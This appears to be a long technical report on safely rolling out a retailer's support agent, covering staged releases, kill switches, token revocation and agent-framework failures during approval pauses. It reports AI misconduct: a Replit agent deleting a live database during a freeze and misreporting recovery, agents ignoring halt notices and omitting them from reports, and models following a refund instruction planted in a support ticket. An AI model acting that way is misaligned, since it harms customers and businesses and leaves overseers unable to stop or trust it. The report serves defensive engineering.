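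*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends showing a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough to reveal slow responses and error messages, but not this refund fault. At 5%, only four wrong refunds would have gone out in the first 48 hours. Even at 10%, staff would not recognise the fault until the fifth day.

A small stage can also lower *k* and *L*, because staff can check every refund. At 5%, the agent pays about seven refunds a day, five justified and two wrong. If an employee reads them all the next morning, the first wrong refund is enough to reveal the fault within a day, and the total falls from 12 to about 3.

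These figures leave out the cap of 20 refunds a day, which would reduce the loss in a full launch but would have no effect at 5%. They also assume that refunds stop the moment someone uses the switch.

### What a small stage misses

The formula gives the damage from a fault that is noticed, but a rare fault may not appear during the stage. A week at 5% covers 700 conversations. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000, the chance of seeing none is 0.999^700, or about 50%. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the retailer needs about 3,000 conversations without the fault, since 0.999^*n* falls below 0.05 at about *n* = 3,000. That takes 30 days at a 5% share and 6 days at 25%. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean cases rule out rates above 3/*n* with the same confidence.

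A conversation counts as clean only if someone has checked it or enough time has passed for a complaint to arrive. It must also be a case where the error being measured could have occurred. In a week at 5%, the agent would pay only about 35 justified refunds, so even if every amount were correct, the retailer could rule out only error rates above roughly 8% for refund amounts.

The acceptable fault rate depends on the connector. At full use, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means two faults a day. For refunds of up to $50, that costs at most $100 a day, which the retailer may accept. But two emails a day that disclose a customer's address would be intolerable. The retailer cannot prove such an email connector safe through live stages in any reasonable time, so it has to rely on fixed recipients and standard messages.

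The share also doesn't limit the harm from a single catastrophic action. If the agent can send the whole customer database to a stranger, it can do so in one conversation in the 5% group. Google argues that damage is proportional to the traffic exposed, but this applies to failed requests, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. Only a narrower scope or a cap on single actions (covered in the previous section) reduces the harm the worst action can do.

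In the formula, *p* is also constant, but attackers can change it. Someone who discovers during the 5% stage that a certain story always earns a refund can wait until the connector is open to everyone, then use the story from hundreds of accounts on the first day. *p* can also change with the season. A clean trial in October is weak evidence about December, when far more orders carry gift messages.

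Some damage may also appear only outside the trial group. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes a case at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders. Engineers changed a data format, and the old version of the software then had more errors than the new one because it could not read the new data. The retailer could have the same problem if its refund agent writes ticket notes that staff or other agents misread. It should therefore also watch totals for the whole business, such as complaints and money refunded.

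### Promotion checks and rollback conditions

A promotion check is the written condition that must hold before a rollout moves to its next stage. The retailer should write it and set the number of cases before the stage begins. Otherwise a team that looks at the results every day can widen the rollout on the first good day.

For refunds, the checks might look like this:

| Stage | Move on when |
|---|---|
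| Replay of 60,000 past conversations | Staff have examined every refund that differs from theirs, and fewer than 60 were wrong |
| Shadow mode, two weeks | The rate of wrong proposals is no higher than in replay |
| Staff only, 30 refunds | Every amount is right, repeated requests pay once, and a drill of the kill switch has succeeded |
| 5% of customers, every refund approved, two weeks | Supervisors found at most 2 wrong proposals in 1,400 conversations |
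| 5%, refunds up to $50 without approval, two weeks | Staff found at most 2 wrong refunds in 1,400 conversations, including the last three days |
| 25%, same limits, one week | Staff found at most 5 wrong refunds in 3,500 conversations and cleared the overflow daily |
| Everyone, same limits | Any rise in the cap is a separate step with its own check |

These thresholds are examples, and the retailer can calculate how often they will give the wrong result. An agent that pays a wrong refund in 1 of 200 conversations would pass either 5% check about 3% of the time. One that does so in 1 of 1,000 conversations would fail about 17% of the time and need another two weeks. The stages with customers take at least five weeks, so the earlier assumption of two weeks per connector suits order lookup better than refunds.

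Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools during a stage restarts the count. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats each version that emerges during a trial as a new candidate, unless a separately justified procedure covers the changes. It also calls for an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop, so the retailer should name the person on each shift who can close the connector without asking anyone.

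Rollback conditions work best if they differ in urgency. CloudKitchens first rolled back a release whenever any check failed, and unreliable measurements caused so many false alarms that engineers grew frustrated. The company then sorted its checks into three levels, according to Dauginis and Chen. The most reliable trigger an immediate rollback, others page an engineer, and untested ones only record data until they prove themselves. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests leakage alerts and unusual patterns of tool calls as triggers for agents. The retailer might use these:

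- Close the connector at once if the agent refunds an order that belongs to someone else, pays the same refund twice, exceeds a cap or shows one customer another's data.
- Call the supervisor if the agent reaches its daily cap before noon, or if refunds per conversation are double those in the comparison group.
- Only record the length of conversations, the number of lookups per refund and other measures whose normal range nobody knows yet.

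After closing the connector, the retailer goes back to the last stage at which the fault could not have reached a customer. For most faults, this is shadow mode.

Comparing small groups requires a test that works on small samples. CloudKitchens found that Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a split between two groups is by chance, worked much better for this than its earlier method. Suppose that in one week, 14 of the 700 customers in the 5% group complain about a refund, as do 133 of the other 13,300. If the agent made no difference, 14 or more of the 147 complaints would come from the small group less than 2% of the time. That probability is low enough to justify pausing the rollout and reading the complaints.

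### What staged release has achieved

Most of the measured evidence comes from ordinary software. CloudKitchens' staged releases blocked more than 1,100 bad versions in the third quarter of 2025, by the company's own count. Dauginis and Chen, who describe these releases, do not report how many bad versions got through. The company used to release to its three regions one at a time, an hour apart, so the first stage covered 33% of traffic. Many bad versions reached the third region because nobody noticed the fault in time. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, after the company improved its checks, it caught 82% more bad releases while the number of staged releases grew by 28%.

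The messaging company Slack found that its own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. It set a goal of catching bad releases before they reached 10% of its servers. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that by January 2025 the hours of customer impact had fallen 90% from their peak in early 2024, and that the improvement became dramatic once the company introduced automatic rollback. Slack ran many projects at the same time and measured from its worst quarter, so the figure overstates the effect of staging alone. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

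These results may not carry over fully to agents. A bad release of ordinary software often causes crashes and error messages within minutes, whereas an agent's wrong refund looks like any other successful request. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the research on canary releases concerns ordinary software, and that little formal research has examined releasing models while the data they work on is changing.

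Nubank's case is the closest to the retailer's. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Each variant began at 1% of traffic. The first could only search help articles and hand the customer to a person. Later ones could also look up deliveries and customer data, and eventually reissue a card. Customer satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of cases resolved without staff rose by 29 points.

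Gupta and colleagues credit these gains mainly to careful evaluation before release. They did not compare staged launches with unstaged ones, and their live results cover satisfaction and self-service rather than wrongly reissued cards. Their 1% figure also comes from a company with more than 100 million users. A retailer that copied it would get 20 conversations and about one justified refund a day.

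## Building a switch that works without the agent's cooperation

The loss estimates for a staged rollout assumed that refunds stop as soon as someone closes the connector. The actual delay depends on which part of the system the switch acts on. A switch can refuse the agent's calls, cancel its credentials, block its network traffic, end its program or cut it off from its model, and each of these can leave something running. Asking the agent to stop takes less work to set up, but it works only with some models and only some of the time.

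### Why an instruction is not a switch

On 18 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, a programming agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the product. Lemkin wrote that the system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

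The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's access to the database, since the deletion went through. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, which protects the live data whether or not the agent follows instructions. Most of the published detail comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own explanations, and the agent was unreliable. It said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

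One incident cannot show how often agents obey such orders. Munirathinam (2026) measured this in a single-author preprint, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, by having a server display notices to agents working on it. The notices don't block anything. Munirathinam used a "deny" notice to ask an agent to disconnect before it starts, and a "halt" notice to ask a working agent to issue no more commands.

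In the main "deny" test, each agent had to connect to a server and check its free disk space. Over 20 trials per model, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, GPT-4o withdrew 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew 11 times. Together, the four withdrew in 82.5% of trials. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, registered the notice in only three trials and never withdrew. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four out of five trials when its instructions included a claim that the owner had authorised the check. Going ahead is reasonable if the claim is true, but an attacker could plant the same claim.

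For the "halt" test, Munirathinam gave the agents the longer job of checking the server's disk, memory and workload, and sent the notice after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. When the notice appeared in a command's output, their final reports never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, the agents mentioned it every time but still finished the job. With the notice in the output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 20.

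Munirathinam then tested a program around the agent that scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the agent's loop when it found one, so the model no longer decided whether to stop. The program stopped all 120 trials across six models and never triggered in 60 trials without a notice. On the same simulated task, the notice alone stopped 28 of 120 trials (23%). Munirathinam acknowledges that the loop cannot continue once the program has seen the notice, so a perfect score is to be expected. The test shows that the code worked with six real models, but it would not stop an agent running outside that loop.

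The models in the "deny" and "halt" tests date from 2024 and 2025, although the test of the enforcing program also included the newer Claude Sonnet 5. Current models may comply more often, and a company could run the same test on the models it uses. Even a high compliance rate would not make the notice a switch, because the tested agents had harmless tasks and nobody had hijacked them. In other researchers' tests, some models have acted to prevent their own shutdown. A message to the agent is still useful after the real switch has blocked refunds, because it can make the agent less likely to keep promising them.

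### Where a stop can act

Companies are experimenting with layers of defences that can stop agents and shut down the resources they need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The retailer also needs more than one layer, because parts of its agent can keep working separately. The main program may queue refunds for another program to send later, or hand part of a task to a helper agent, or sub-agent. Someone may have copied the refund token, and the software that hosts the agent may restart it whenever it stops.

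| Where the stop acts | What it stops | How soon | What can survive | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at the gateway | All calls through the gateway to the chosen connector | At the next call, or when a cached flag expires | Calls that bypass the gateway, including a thief's | Support supervisor |
| Credentials | Everyone who uses the credential, including a thief | At once, or when the access token expires | Unexpired access tokens, any other credentials | Administrator of the account at the service |
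| Network | Traffic from chosen machines to the service | When the rule reaches every machine | Connections already open, copies on other machines | Network staff |
| Agent's process | The program on that machine | Within seconds if forced | Queued jobs, helper agents elsewhere, credentials, automatic restarts | Staff who run the servers |
| Link to the model | New decisions by the model | At the next request to the model | Calls the model has already output, queued jobs, a backup model | Administrator of the model account |

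None of these recalls a request that the payment company has already received.

The gateway flag is a stored value, such as `refunds_open`, that the gateway reads before it passes on a refund call. When a supervisor sets the value to false, the gateway returns an error instead, whether the call comes from a conversation, a queued job or a helper agent, so the supervisor does not have to find them all. This works only with complete mediation, meaning that every path to an effect passes through the point where it can be refused. The retailer can get close to this by keeping the refund token only in the gateway, so that the agent's program has no token to leak or to use on another route. An engineer's old test script with its own token could still bypass the gateway.

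Gateways may cache the flag, which means keeping a copy for a short time to avoid looking it up on every call. If a faulty agent acts 10 times a minute and the gateway caches the flag for 30 seconds, up to 10 × 0.5 = 5 more actions go through after the supervisor uses the switch. The average is 2.5 if the supervisor acts at a random point in the 30 seconds. Caching helps a system with thousands of calls a second, but when an agent handles 83 conversations an hour, the gateway can look up the flag for every refund.

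A network block is a firewall rule that stops traffic between the agent's machines and an outside service. It works even if the agent's program bypasses the gateway, as long as the program runs on one of those machines. The agent should have its own machines, because if it shares them with the retailer's website, blocking the payment company would also prevent customers from paying for new orders. A firewall rule may apply only to new connections, in which case staff have to close the open ones separately.

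Ending the agent's process stops whatever that process was about to do. Many hosting systems treat this as a crash and restart it, so the operator has to set the desired number of copies to zero. The program that sends queued refunds needs its own stop, because it may not use a model or depend on the agent's process.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre includes cutting the link to the model in its advice. This prevents the agent from choosing any new action, but the retailer's program may still carry out the calls in the last response it received. The program needs a fixed message that passes waiting customers to staff, because the agent can no longer write replies. Automatic switching to a backup model must be turned off.

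### How a service revokes a token

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard way for a program to cancel its own tokens. The standard, also known as RFC 7009, applies to services that use OAuth and offer this feature. The request goes to the service's authorisation server, which issues the tokens:

1. The retailer's software finds the address for revocation requests, either in the service's documentation or through automatic discovery. The retailer should do this when it builds the switch.
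2. The software sends the token over an encrypted connection, along with the credentials that identify the software itself. It can add a hint about whether the token is an access token or a refresh token.
3. The server checks those credentials and whether it issued the token to this software. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
4. The server invalidates the token. This should take effect immediately, although some of the service's machines may learn of it later than others.
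5. The server may also invalidate related tokens. After revoking a refresh token, it should cancel the access tokens from the same authorisation if it supports revoking access tokens. After revoking an access token, it may leave the refresh token valid.
6. The server replies. Code 200 means that the submitted token is no longer valid. Code 503 means that the software must assume the token still exists, and it can try again after a delay.

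A 200 reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the agent has lost access, because the server also returns 200 for a token that was already invalid. Some services issue a new refresh token each time the software uses the old one, so a switch that submits an outdated copy can receive a 200 while the agent's current token still works. A safer switch reads the current token from where the agent's software stores it, then confirms the result by trying a harmless read with the agent's credentials.

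The check in step 3 also affects the order in which staff shut things down. If only the agent's program holds the token and the credentials, ending that program first may destroy what the switch needs to request revocation. Staff would then have to remove the agent's access through the service's own administration page, if it has one. Keeping the tokens in the gateway avoids this.

#### Why access can outlast revocation

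The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. One reason is that some access tokens contain their own permissions and expiry time, in a form the service can verify without contacting the authorisation server. The service therefore can't tell that such a token has been revoked unless the two systems have a separate way to share revocations. Revoking the refresh token prevents the agent from getting another access token, but the one it already has may work until it expires.

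At 10 actions a minute, a token with 60 minutes left allows 600 more actions. If each were a $50 refund, the retailer would lose $30,000 after revoking the refresh token. The daily cap of 20 refunds would keep the loss to $1,000 as long as the calls passed through the gateway. A thief using a copied token from another machine would bypass the gateway, and therefore both the daily cap and the $50 limit.

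A shorter token lifetime reduces the delay proportionally, so a token with five minutes left would allow 50 actions. Another design uses tokens that only refer to a record at the authorisation server. The service looks up the record on every call, so it can refuse a revoked token at once, but the lookups add traffic. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave this choice to the service. Before connecting, the retailer should therefore ask each provider how long its access tokens last and whether revoking a refresh token also cancels them.

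Some servers revoke more than the standard requires. According to Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*, the company's server also invalidates every other token issued to the same software for the same user, and deletes any stored authorisation. This is convenient in an emergency, but if the retailer had registered two connectors at such a server under one software identity and one user, closing either connector would also close the other.

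For an ordinary refund fault, the supervisor would set the gateway flag first, because it takes effect within seconds and is easy to reverse. The retailer also has to revoke the token if someone may have copied it. Shutting down the process or the model link makes sense when the agent misbehaves in ways that staff cannot trace to one connector.

### Scope, failures and control

The retailer can give its gateway one flag for all agents, one for each agent and one for each connector, and let a call through only if every flag that applies to it is on. Turning off only refunds would leave staff with about 100 refunds a day, or 100 minutes of work at a minute each, while the agent kept answering other questions. Turning off the agent would leave them with all 2,000 conversations. A supervisor who is unsure whether something is wrong will probably turn off refunds sooner than the whole agent.

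But the supervisor has to know which connector to close. In the gift-message attack on Anna, closing either order lookup or email would have stopped the leak, but closing refunds would not have. When staff cannot tell which connectors a fault involves, they should stop the whole agent and investigate afterwards. A switch that stops every agent is for problems with a shared cause, such as a stolen gateway credential or a faulty model update.

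#### When the switch itself breaks

If the database that stores the flag is down, the gateway can either refuse the call (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). A gateway that fails open gives no protection during the outage, so an attacker who can cause an outage can disable the switch. Munirathinam used both approaches. An unreadable notice counts as "deny", but the version for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, lets requests through if the notice program does not respond, so that a fault in that program cannot block the whole system.

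Refunds and email should fail closed. If the flag database is unavailable 0.1% of the time, refunds stop for about 43 minutes a month, which would delay only around 3 of the month's 3,000. Failing open for a few minutes is easier to justify for order lookup, provided the code still limits customers to their own orders. A connector with no flag should count as closed, so that a new connector stays off until someone deliberately turns it on.

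#### Who can use it, and how fast

The agent's account must not have permission to change the flags. Otherwise a hijacked agent could reopen its own connectors or close another agent's. Supervisors need their own accounts for the switch and a login that does not depend on systems the agent can alter. At least two people on each shift should have access, and they should be able to use the switch for refunds without the person who administers the payment account.

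Even a supervisor who reacts quickly can be too slow. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that in April 2026 an agent deleted three months of customer data at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. Nobody could have noticed, decided and pressed a button in that time. For actions this fast, the retailer has to rely on narrow scopes and caps, and on a gateway that automatically closes a connector when the agent breaks a clear limit, for example by issuing a second refund for the same order.

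#### Preventing a relaunch

A stopped agent can start again without anyone deciding to restart it. A scheduled job or an unrelated software update may launch it, or a second copy may take over on another machine. The agent's program should therefore check the agent's flag at startup and exit if it is off. This check relies on the retailer's code rather than on the model, but an old copy of the code might lack it. The gateway should therefore also refuse calls under that agent's identity, wherever they come from, until staff restore its access.

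#### Keeping a record

The gateway should log every call, refusal and flag change, with the time and, for flag changes, the name of the person responsible. The agent needs no access to this log, and its account should not be able to write to it. Otherwise an insider could ask the agent to delete entries, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's firewall example. The agent's own description of events is no substitute for a log, as the Replit case showed.

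### What three products switch off

Several companies sell what they call a kill switch for agents. Okta, MuleSoft and CrowdStrike have each published enough detail to show which part of the system theirs acts on.

Okta, whose software manages logins and permissions, uses the name "kill switch" for a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, and then the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. An operator who follows only the three steps may therefore leave the 600-action gap open. Disabling the authorisation server also affects any other agents that get their tokens from it.

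Okta's procedure does not start automatically when an agent misbehaves. The company advises customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It plans to add automatic triggers but had not released any when it published this guidance. The retailer would also have to check who issued its refund token, because disabling the agent in Okta would not cancel a token that the payment company issued.

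MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, puts its switch in a gateway between agents and models. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two policies that customers apply to each model proxy, the program through which an agent reaches a model. One policy flags suspicious behaviour, and the other blocks an agent's identity after an administrator reviews the flags and decides to quarantine it. The administrator can reverse the quarantine, and an audit log records who did what. The feature works only on gateways that the customer runs itself.

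As documented, MuleSoft's quarantine cuts the agent's link to the model. That would not stop a queued refund, which needs no model, although MuleSoft claims that quarantine "stops the agent from acting". An agent could also keep working through any model proxy that lacks the blocking policy. The detection and blocking policies must identify the agent in the same way, and the blocking policy compares identifiers character by character, so one typing error in a manually entered identifier would leave the agent running. If the customer adds no detection rules, the detection policy passes every request and flags nothing.

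The security company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. In September, one of its executives had told SiliconANGLE that the company did not have a kill switch in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike claims in its press release that security staff can stop an agent where it runs, keep it from launching again on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. An authorised administrator must trigger the switch, and an audit trail records each use.

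According to the same release, the stop works first at the gateway and "soon on the endpoint", the computer where the agent runs. CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate* says the gateway control cuts off access to designated models and providers, and lists switching off a particular type of agent there as "coming soon". If a retailer's support agent and stock-planning agent used the same model through that gateway, cutting off the model to stop one would therefore probably stop both. As with MuleSoft's quarantine, refunds already in a queue could still go out.

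Other vendors also offer kill switches for agents, although CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told CNBC that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several, including one from Straiker that can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools. By that description, it is closer than CrowdStrike's to what the retailer needs for refunds. Trust3 AI's product can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

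Ariel Parnes of Mitiga argued in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga sells security services, but the point applies to any manual switch. A separate identity for each agent and a log at the gateway make both tasks easier.

A retailer that buys one of these three products still needs its own flag for each connector. Okta's procedure controls whether the agent can get tokens, and MuleSoft's and CrowdStrike's gateways control its access to models. None of the three product descriptions includes a control that turns off refunds but leaves order lookup on. They also don't give a measured time from the command to the last effect (MuleSoft promises to act "instantly" and CrowdStrike "rapidly"), so a buyer has to time the switch on its own system.

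## Actions already under way when the switch is used

A buyer who times a kill switch may see effects land after the software has reported a stop, and not only because the outside service had already received the requests. The framework that runs the agent can also be the cause, because its pause and cancel functions do less than their names suggest. In *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, Khan tested six frameworks against four conditions:

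1. While a run waits for approval, no gated action takes effect. A gated action is one that is supposed to wait for the decision.
2. An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
3. After a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Khan tested six frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None met all four criteria. Khan used fixed scripts in place of a language model, so each framework received the same actions every time and any failure had to come from the framework.

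### A refusal that comes too late

Suppose a customer reports that a $40 parcel never arrived. The retailer requires a supervisor's approval for refunds but not for standard emails.

- At 10:00:00, the model outputs two calls in one response: a $40 refund and an email announcing it.
- Within the same second, the framework starts both. The refund reaches its approval step and waits. The email has no approval step, so the email service accepts it.
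- At 10:00:01, the framework reports that the run is paused, and the refund appears on the supervisor's screen.
- At 10:04, the supervisor sees that the courier has a signature for the parcel and refuses. The retailer pays nothing, but the customer already has an email promising $40.

A faster supervisor could not have prevented the second action in Khan's tests, because the action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action went ahead in all 20 trials at every length. In a separate demonstration, a real web request arrived about half a second before the scripted refusal.

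The five frameworks that failed in this way are four independent designs, since two are versions of LangGraph. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, and Khan left it out of this count.

To find out which actions still run during a pause, Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph, each with one approval step and one to three effects. LangGraph works in rounds, running everything that is ready in parallel before starting the next round. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval step went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later rounds did, and neither did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same path.

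The retailer can therefore prevent the false announcement by letting the model request only the refund and having its own code send the email once the payment company has accepted the refund.

Whether the frameworks are at fault is debatable. Nobody had asked for approval of the email, so the maintainers could say they intended this behaviour, and Khan leaves that question to them. But a supervisor who sees "paused" will probably assume that the agent is doing nothing.

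Strands Agents, another framework, lets developers interrupt a whole batch of tool calls before any of them runs. If the supervisor refuses, every call in the batch returns an error. Interrupting the batch would have held the email, but it would also have delayed any harmless lookup in the same batch.

### Actions that run twice or too late

Khan's other tests gave more varied results:

| Framework | Repeats an action on resuming | Late effect after cancelling | Late effect after a timeout |
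|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes, from blocking code | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No | Yes, from blocking code | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Yes, from blocking code | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Yes, from blocking code | No |
| CrewAI | Not tested | Yes, from blocking code | Reports the timeout only after the effect has landed |

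The actions repeat because LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning. Suppose one step in the retailer's code pays a $40 refund and then requests a supervisor's approval for a further $15 as goodwill. When the supervisor approves, the step restarts and pays the $40 again. *Durable Agent Workflows Need Idempotency Before They Need Checkpoints* notes the warning in LangGraph's documentation that any effect before an approval request must be safe to repeat. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the problem by keeping the results of finished work.

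A crash can cause the same repetition. If the refund succeeds but the program crashes before recording it, the program's records won't show the refund. LangGraph can save its state at different times. According to its documentation, the "sync" setting finishes each save before the next step starts. Khan found that a crash during a save could still make a finished step run again on some machines but not others.

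Whether an action can still take effect after it is cancelled depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt code that hands back control while it waits for a reply, but not code that blocks a separate thread until the reply arrives. A refund tool written the second way still issues the refund after the operator has seen "cancelled". In JavaScript, even code that hands back control kept running after cancellation. Two versions of the same refund tool can therefore behave differently when someone cancels, and the operator's screen doesn't show which one is in use.

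The software around the framework can add its own errors. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes two. In the first, a stop arrives while the program is waiting to retry, and the program treats it as an ordinary failure. In the second, a stop closes an open approval request, and the model receives the message "denied, do not retry". The retailer's agent might then tell a customer that staff had refused a refund when nobody had reviewed the request.

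A timeout often means only that the calling program has stopped waiting. If that program then tries again, the retailer may pay twice. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested a deadline set by the surrounding program. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem in advance. However, tianpan.co's *The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes* (2026) reports that timeouts don't stop the work in that framework's streamed runs because of an open issue with cancelling them.

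### How often models trigger the failure

The scripts show that the frameworks allow an action to run during a pause, but only if a model requests two actions together. Khan gave several models ten invented tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they requested a consequential action in the same response as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it called the consequential action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

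Khan then tested live models on LangGraph with three tasks known to provoke this behaviour. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The two models with the highest rates were released in 2024, and newer models may group their calls more or less often.

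The 18% rate measures how often these models group calls on tasks chosen to make them do so. Khan's test program put the approval step on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action was certain to run whenever the model grouped its calls. The rate is therefore not the probability that a refund goes out without its approval.

On more realistic work, the models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. None of the 71 responses that requested a change to a record also requested a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 responses with changes, and the Claude model never did. Khan calls the everyday risk "latent" because it depends on the models' habit of making changes one at a time, which no framework enforces.

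The retailer's risk is higher than these figures suggest, because telling the customer about a refund is a separate action from issuing it. Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two separate changes, such as releasing software and notifying a team, and GPT-4o requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. If the retailer's model requested the email and the refund together for a sixth of its 100 daily refunds, and supervisors refused one refund in 50, then about every three days a customer would receive an email announcing a refund that supervisors had refused.

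Attackers can also get a model to request an action alongside lookups. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds ran during the pause, before the supervisor's refusal.

Evidence from real deployments is more limited. Khan collected 13 public bug reports. Six concerned repeated actions, five parallel approvals and two cancellation. None of the five on parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding.

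### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. Before a tool contacts an outside service, its code sends SoundGate an identifier for the run and a key for the action. SoundGate then makes these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with the same run and key, it refuses this one as a duplicate.
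3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action, and the tool contacts the service.

With SoundGate in place, Khan could not reproduce any of the failures on the six frameworks, and no action escaped in another 1,200 live runs. But if the retailer required approval only for refunds, SoundGate would still release the retailer's email at the last check. To prevent this, the retailer would have to require approval for the email too, and a supervisor who rejected the refund would also have to reject the email.

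In 20 τ-bench conversations lasting about 37 seconds each, SoundGate added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per write and released all 20 legitimate writes. Saving each decision to disk, so that a restart does not erase cancellations, raised the median delay to roughly 7–11 milliseconds in a separate speed test. The code that connects a Python tool to SoundGate is 22 lines long, but finding every tool that can cause an effect takes more work.

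That search matters because SoundGate, like the retailer's gateway, works only if every action passes through it. Khan demonstrates two Linux mechanisms that block a tool's network traffic to every address except SoundGate's, so a tool that someone forgot to route through SoundGate fails with a visible error. The retailer already gets much of this protection for refunds if it keeps the payment token only in its gateway, and it could build the same five checks there.

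To block later calls, the gateway must apply the stop command as well as receive it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers revoked an agent's access after the first of its two actions had finished, then waited until two receivers had confirmed the change. The gateway refused later calls in normal runs, but in runs with a selective fault those calls still reached the tool server. The researchers checked the outcome by looking for changes in the files and database, which is safer than relying on the confirmations.

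There is also a short gap between checking an action and carrying it out. SoundGate cannot recall an action it has released, so a cancellation that arrives a moment later is too late. *Airlock* narrows the gap by checking permission again at the last moment, under a lock that stop commands must also acquire. A stop therefore cannot take effect during the check, only before the action is recorded or after it.

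A gate has a clear advantage over emptying the queue of pending actions. In *Airlock*'s tests with several agents, only 1 of 76 preventable harmful effects had been requested when the alarm went off, so emptying the queue would have stopped only that one. The other 75 were still to come, from work that had not yet run on the faulty data.

#### What Temporal fixes

Companies that run long jobs often use a durable-execution engine, which records each step so that a job can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a well-known engine. Temporal did not repeat finished actions, even when Khan forced it to rebuild a run from its full history. But a parallel action still went ahead during an approval pause, and an action that ran past its time limit still took effect. Cancellation worked only when the tool regularly reported back to Temporal, because that is how the tool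 receives the cancellation.

Temporal doesn't promise in its documentation that waiting in one branch will pause the others, so Khan does not count the parallel action as a broken promise. Khan recommends engines like Temporal for new systems, although the tests suggest that a retailer would still need a gate for the other three problems.

Moving an existing agent to Temporal would also mean rewriting much of it. An engine that rebuilds a run from its history needs the program to make the same choices each time, and a model may choose differently. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) gives this as the reason agent frameworks save snapshots of their state instead. Temporal keeps unpredictable work, such as model calls, in separate activities and records their results.

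### How far others have confirmed it

Khan alone found the problem, measured it and built the remedy, so independent checks matter more than usual. The scripted tests are the strongest part of the work because they give the same result each time and need no access to an AI model. Khan has released SoundGate as an installable package and promises to publish the full test code once the paper is accepted. Khan's mathematical proofs and automated checks of SoundGate's decision logic exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed. The proofs cover a model of that logic but not the network and operating system around it.

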